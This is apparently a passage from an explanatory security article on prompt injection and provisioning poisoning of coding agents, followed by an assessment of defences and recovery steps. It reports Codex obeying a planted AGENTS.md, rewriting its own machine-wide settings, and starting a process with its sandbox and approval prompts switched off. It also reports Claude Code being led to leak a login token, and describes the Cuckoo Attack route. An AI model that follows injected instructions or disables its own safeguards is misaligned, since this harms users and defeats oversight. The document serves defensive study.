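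Nobody knows how the customer's AGENTS.md file got into the Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Forever showed that a web page can save a file with that name there without the user's approval in Chrome, Edge and Firefox, which only displayed a notification. Brave asked for approval. A malicious website is therefore a possible source, but Forever did not trace the customer's file to one.

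Forever argues that the danger comes from developers trusting the Downloads folder as they would a project folder. They read a project's instruction file when they first work in the folder and expect it to stay the same afterwards, but websites can add files to Downloads at any time. About half of Forever's customers run agents in Downloads. Claude Code also reads instruction files in the folders above the one where it starts, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, so a file in Downloads can affect a session in any subfolder.

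### How one session configures the next

Forever's researchers then reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions and added an MCP server to its own settings. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, loaded the new entry and ran the attacker's command. When Codex's sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, blocked network access, the agent started another process with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. Forever says the model came up with this step itself.

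For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own instruction file. It led the agent to change one project's settings so that the agent's requests, along with the user's login token, went to the researchers' server. The researchers could then use that user's account. In the next session, the server could also reply in place of the model and send commands for the agent to run.

| Test | What the agent did | Success rate |
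|---|---|---|
| Codex | Changed settings for the whole machine | More than 90% |
| Claude Code | Changed settings for one project | About half |
| Claude Code | Ran the researchers' code in the same session | About a fifth |

These rates come from Forever, and Cornelißen notes that nobody has independently verified them. Cornelißen applies the figure of one half to changing the setting, while *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* applies it to running code afterwards. The same article says that the Codex rate came from tests with a harmless payload that opened the calculator. Forever describes running the real malicious package on Codex, so it may have used both payloads.

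Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, although both advise people to start agents in a project's own directory. Forever wrote, "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch." It considers an agent that follows an instruction file to be working as designed. The results suggest that the vendors have more influence than this implies. Claude Code normally asks for approval before it changes the setting, and it often refused, which probably explains much of its lower rate. The comparison is rough, though, because the two agents received different files and made different changes.

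The Codex attack starts as a prompt injection and becomes provisioning poisoning because the altered settings remain after someone deletes the instruction file. The user trusted those settings when they first configured Codex, but the agent rewrote them during a later session. New Codex sessions then load the attacker's addition, even from a clean project folder. The change to Claude Code also persists, but only within one project.

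### The Cuckoo Attack

A year earlier, in September 2025, *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) demonstrated a similar route, testing nine pairings of coding agents and code editors. The attacker had no access to the victim's computer and could only publish or edit material online, such as a setup guide. The victim watched what the agent did and would not have approved an obviously destructive command.

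The attack worked because the user had asked for a change to a configuration file, so when the agent followed the guide and edited the file, the edit looked like part of the job. Many configuration files can hold commands as well as settings, and the editor runs those commands during routine work, such as building a project, often without showing them. Once a setup works, people rarely look at the file again, which protects the attacker. Liu and colleagues call this habit "configure and forget". In their user study, more than half of the participants delegated such configuration tasks to agents.

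The researchers planted a payload in all nine pairings and achieved full command execution with every agent except Cursor. Two major vendors had acknowledged their reports by the time the researchers submitted the paper. The results apply to products as of September 2025 and don't show which current versions are vulnerable. Forever's tests suggest that the general weakness lasted into October 2026, but they covered only two agents and used a different method.

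In the Cuckoo Attack, the hidden command was already in the file when the user granted trust by accepting the edit, but it took effect only later, when the user built the project or reopened it. The user could therefore have caught the command before accepting the edit, but only by reading the finished file and not just the agent's description of its work. In the AIR experiment, the harmful content didn't yet exist when the reviewers looked, so they couldn't have caught it. Developers also share configuration files with their code, and Liu and colleagues warn that an infected file could spread to other people this way.

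Ordinary malware can make the same kind of change without persuading an agent to do anything. Tenable describes malware that searches a developer's machine for coding agents and adds a hook, a command that runs automatically, to the settings of each one it finds. From then on the malware runs whenever the developer starts a session. Trent reports that the Shai-Hulud family of malware has added such commands to the settings of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code. Uninstalling the infected package may not help, because the altered settings are stored elsewhere on the machine.

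## Proposed defences and what each would catch

In Microsoft's 2025 white paper, Bryan and colleagues named provisioning poisoning but offered only general design advice for agent systems. Each agent should have a unique identifier, so that an organisation can give it narrow permissions and trace actions back to it. Fixed rules should control which steps run and which tools and data an agent can use at each step. Isolation should keep the agent away from anything it doesn't need, and logs should let operators notice failures in time. These controls mostly act once an agent is running. They could limit the damage from a poisoned agent, but none checks whether its instructions are the ones its developer approved.

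Microsoft's June 2026 revision advises organisations to treat every outside component an agent can use as part of the software supply chain. It recommends a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each agent, signature and provenance checks before installation, scans of registries for hidden instructions, and version pinning with monitoring for changes. It also recommends issuing each agent a verifiable credential at provisioning. The announcement gives no test results for these controls, but most of them come from conventional software security, where they have a track record.

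### Inventories and signatures

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists all the components in a piece of software. Microsoft wants an agent's SBOM to include its prompt templates, tool descriptions, plugins and MCP servers as well as its code. When someone discovers a malicious plugin, an organisation can look up which of its agents use it. Microsoft's *SBOM and Signing* adds that an SBOM helps verify that a deployed agent matches what the developers built.

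A software bill of materials (SBOM) can reveal a poisoned prompt only if its entries are detailed enough. An entry that reads "support prompt, version 12" would stay the same if an attacker added text to the finished prompt. An entry that includes the prompt's hash would change, because a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes it. But if a poisoned pipeline also writes the SBOM, it will record the hash of the poisoned prompt.

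A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Many open-source projects sign through Sigstore, a public service that saves them from having to guard a long-lived key. The build proves its identity with a token, and Sigstore issues a certificate for signing under that identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a similar specification for AI models, in which one signature covers all of a model's files. Checking that signature would expose the direct edits to neurons that Microsoft's researchers demonstrated, provided the developer signed the model before the attacker edited it. The signature would still be valid if the model had learned a backdoor from poisoned training data before signing.

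*Signing ML Artifacts* argues that signatures force an attacker who wants to stay hidden to compromise several parties, such as the model's build system and the issuer of signing certificates. But an attack in May 2026 showed that compromising one build can be enough.

### Provenance and the TanStack attack

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and which build process produced an artifact. The main specification for these records is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, which defines three levels for builds:

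| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the build ran | Mistakes, since the record is trivial to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from build steps | Tampering during the build |

A valid record can stop an attack only if someone compares it with what they expected, such as a particular repository and build platform.

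According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an outsider's pull request to TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries, ran code with the project's own privileges and planted files in a cache that the release process later used. The planted code then took the release's identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

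The malicious packages had valid attestations, which correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and build platform. Several reports described the packages as meeting Build Level 3, but according to SLSA, the platform provided only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. A Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. Both release runs ended in failure, so a simpler check, an alert for packages published by failed runs, could also have exposed the attack within minutes.

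An agent pipeline that assembles prompts on shared build machines has the same weakness. If one job can alter files that a later job uses, the later job's record will be accurate but the prompt will still be poisoned.

### Pinning, scanning and credentials

Microsoft's incident response team gives an example of why tool descriptions need pinning. A finance agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details, and the server's developer edits the tool's description to add an instruction to send along a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices. The tool's name and visible summary stay the same, and in some configurations the new description takes effect without another approval. Microsoft therefore advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to system prompts.

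A pin that stored a hash of an MCP server's description would catch an edit to the description. But the server often runs on its supplier's machines, and the supplier can change what it does without changing the description.

OWASP's entry on agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) extends pinning to prompts and settings. In *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, Velida quotes its advice to pin them by content hash and check the hashes again at runtime. The runtime check matters for Velida's own agent, which handles health data, because the agent loads its system prompt from a cloud configuration store. Anyone who edited the store directly would change the agent at its next restart without leaving a trace in the code's history.

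Registry scanning checks tool descriptions for hidden instructions before anyone installs the tool. It works well against crude attacks, such as a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to read password files. It is much less useful when the harmful instruction could plausibly come from an honest author.

Verifiable credentials protect against impersonation. An agent that receives one at provisioning can prove its identity to other agents, so they no longer have to trust a name or a claimed role. This would stop the impostor "security_agent" in Microsoft's 2025 example. However, a poisoned pipeline would give its poisoned agents genuine credentials. The issuing service could prevent this by first checking the agent's configuration against an approved hash, although Microsoft does not mention such a step in its announcement.

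Available tools do not always enforce these checks. Microsoft's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Mapping* rates the supply-chain coverage of one of the company's toolkits as partial, because signing is optional and one component reports problems without blocking them.

### Permissions and independent approval

Least privilege means giving each account only the access it needs. In a provisioning pipeline, the job that tests a proposed change should not be able to alter the repository, and the job that assembles prompts should not be able to rewrite the approved templates. AWS broke this rule when it gave a build job a token with write access.

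The same principle limits what a poisoned agent can do. A support agent that can't send email outside the company can't forward customer records to an attacker by email. This wouldn't prevent the attack in Microsoft's finance example, because the agent had legitimate access to both the invoices and the outside server. For such cases Microsoft recommends "least agency", which means restricting what an agent may do without asking. A person would have to approve high-impact actions, even those within the agent's permissions.

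Independent approval means nobody can change the pipeline alone. The rule has to cover the pipeline's own steps and the prompt templates, since the attacker in Microsoft's scenario never edits a template. It also has to cover the reference copy that other checks rely on. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* suggests requiring two authorised people to approve any change to a verifier's expectations, because an attacker who can edit the expectations can make a malicious build pass.

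### Microsoft's scenario, check by check

In Microsoft's scenario, an added pipeline step appends a backdoor to each new system prompt. The simplest and most reliable check is to retrieve the prompt from a deployed agent and compare it with the approved text, which shows the extra lines. Because these are in plain language, they probably reveal the trigger as well.

Pipelines often fill in details such as a customer's name, so the defender has to fill in the same details in the approved template before comparing it with the new agent's prompt. The comparison has to run outside the pipeline, against a copy of the template that the pipeline's accounts cannot edit. If the platform adds text each time it calls the model, the stored prompt won't show that text, so the defender needs to examine what the model receives.

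A signature catches a poisoned prompt only if the configuration is signed before the attacker changes it. A pipeline that signs as its last step will sign the poisoned prompt, and the signature will verify correctly. Reviewers can instead sign the approved configuration before it enters the pipeline, so that any text added later makes verification fail. The agent must also refuse to start with any other configuration. DZone's *Supply Chain Security for Prompts and Tools* proposes a similar defence, which combines prompts, tool definitions and permissions into a single signed release and lets agents load only approved releases.

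Whether provenance catches the added step depends on how the attacker added it. If the attacker edited the pipeline's definition in the company's repository, the attestation would list the right repository and pipeline, so a check of those two names would pass. A stricter check, requiring a second person to have approved the exact version of the pipeline that ran, would catch the edit.

A company could also have a separate system assemble the prompt again and compare the results. SLSA recommends such rebuilds for software, where getting identical output can be difficult. Prompts should be easier to reproduce, since assembling one mostly means joining pieces of text. If the second system uses the attacker's version of the pipeline, it will produce the same poisoned prompt and the comparison will miss it.

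Behavioural testing is the weakest check here. As an illustration, suppose that one test prompt in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent tests contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

If one test in a million set off the trigger, it would take roughly 693,000 tests to have an even chance of finding it, and about three million to have a 95% chance. That rate is invented, and a more common trigger would be easier to find. OWASP advises releasing changes in stages and comparing the agent's behaviour before and after, which could miss a rare trigger in the same way, although the hash check that accompanies this advice would work.

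### The defences against the incidents

Provenance would not have stopped the Amazon Q release. AWS built version 1.84.0 through its own process from its own repository, which already contained the malicious commit, so an attestation would have correctly traced the release to its official source. SLSA's newer Source Track is more relevant because it records how each change entered a repository, including who was involved and whether the change met the review requirements. A release rule based on those records could have blocked the commit, unless AWS had exempted the automation account that the attacker used.

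An early public draft of OWASP's supply-chain entry, *ASI04*, used the Amazon Q incident as its first scenario, but OWASP (2025) cited the incident as an example of tool misuse when it launched the final list. Both labels are reasonable, because supply-chain controls could have kept the prompt out of the release, and controls on tool use could have stopped the assistant from deleting files if the prompt had worked.

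The Cline release is the best evidence for provenance checks, because its missing attestation exposed it. These checks are good at catching attackers who bypass the official pipeline, but much worse against those who work through it.

Pinning the skill file would not have caught the change in the AIR experiment, because AIR rewrote a page the file linked to and left the file itself unchanged. That page is part of what Jiang and colleagues call the dynamic supply chain, and a pin could cover it only if the skill included its own copy. Pinning failed for a different reason in Plugin4Shell, where the pin was correct but the coding agents never compared it with the files they installed.

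Scanners can check only what exists when they run, which is why the scanners AIR tried passed its skill. Scanning can also miss harmful material that is present, as the guardrail models did with most of the poisoned training data.

The settings-file attack on Codex bypassed the usual checkpoints because the agent itself added the attacker's server to its configuration. A monitor that compared the settings with an approved copy would have detected the change, and a rule that agents cannot edit their own settings would have prevented it. Microsoft applies a similar rule in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, those agents cannot change their own logic unless someone republishes them.

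The table applies each defence to five cases. The entries are inferences from how the attacks worked, except where AIR ran scanners on its skill.

| Defence | Microsoft's scenario | Amazon Q | AIR skill | Plugin4Shell | Codex settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare what runs with the approved copy | Catches | Catches, if the copy predates the commit | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Signature and provenance | Misses, if signing comes last | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches, if Codex rejects unsigned servers |
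| Second person approves changes | Catches, if it covers pipeline steps | Catches, if nobody is exempt | Misses | Misses | Catches, if it covers settings |
| Version pinning | Misses | Protects users who stay on an older version | Misses | Catches, if the agent verifies the pin | Misses |
| Scan at review | May catch, if it reads the finished prompt | May catch | Missed | Misses | Misses |
| Least privilege | Limits damage | Blocks the attacker's route | Limits damage | Limits damage | Blocks, if settings are read-only |

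Comparing what runs with an approved copy works best of these defences, but that copy must be clean. The comparison doesn't help someone who installs a stranger's skill. It also doesn't catch poisoned training data, because the developer approves the resulting model without knowing about the backdoor. To test these inferences, the OWASP draft recommends that testers plant a poisoned template or plugin in their own system and see which defences detect it.

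### What provenance is worth

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 98 sources on attacks against agents, stresses that provenance does not establish that an artifact behaves safely. A signed tool can have a malicious description, and a verified skill can tell an agent to steal data. The survey calls for provenance records to include evidence about behaviour, such as the permissions a tool needs and the results of running it in a sandbox, and for people to be able to withdraw trust when new evidence appears.

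Provenance narrows the set of people who can tamper with a component. A stranger cannot produce a valid record from a repository they don't control, and an isolated build platform removes more opportunities for tampering. Provenance also speeds up a recall, because a company that knows which build produced each agent can find the affected ones without inspecting them all. These are strong reasons to keep provenance records, but the company still needs to check what the agent's prompt contains. SLSA states that its levels do not address producers who intentionally make malicious software.

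No other single defence fills the gap. A survey by Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them. The survey rated protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairings, partial in 107 and limited in 139. These ratings cover many kinds of attack besides poisoned provisioning, and they depend on which pairings researchers chose to test.

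### Recovery after a poisoned pipeline

Recovery has received much less attention than prevention. Of the 452 safeguards in the survey, 247 aim to prevent attacks. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and two support the wider response, such as notifying people who received a malicious component. The survey's two coders agreed on a safeguard's type only 69% of the time before resolving their differences, so the boundaries between these categories are uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for coding disagreements to explain.

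The company in the earlier example, with 40 clean agents and 60 poisoned ones, should first stop the pipeline so that it doesn't create more poisoned agents, and keep a copy of the altered steps as evidence. It then has to remove the attacker's access, which usually means replacing the pipeline's credentials and checking who can edit it. If it rebuilds the agents before doing this, the attacker can poison the replacements.

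Finding the affected agents is easy if the company recorded which pipeline run created each one. Creation dates are a reasonable substitute, but the company should not rely on them alone. The attacker may have disguised the date of the change, much as the Amazon Q attacker copied the details of a harmless commit, or may have made an earlier change that nobody has found. Comparing all 100 prompts with their approved versions is safer. The search should also include any agents that the 60 created, since these may have inherited instructions or memory from them.

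The company should disable the affected agents and revoke their credentials while it prepares replacements. Rolling an agent back to its first version would only restore the attacker's text. The company should instead build each replacement from the approved template through the repaired pipeline, and start it with an empty or carefully checked memory, since the old agent may have stored something harmful.

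Components released outside the company are harder to recall, since installed copies stay on users' machines, as happened with the malicious skills from skills.sh. Pinning can make this worse, because an installation pinned to a bad version keeps it until someone changes the pin. Publishers need a way to tell users which version to remove, and users need an inventory that shows whether they have it.

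The last job is to find out what the poisoned agents did. The general controls from the 2025 white paper help here, because investigators can use unique identities and good logs to trace each action to an agent. They can also read the trigger in the poisoned prompt, search the logs for requests that contained it, and examine what the agent did next. If the company did not keep those requests, it may have to treat everything the 60 agents could reach as exposed.
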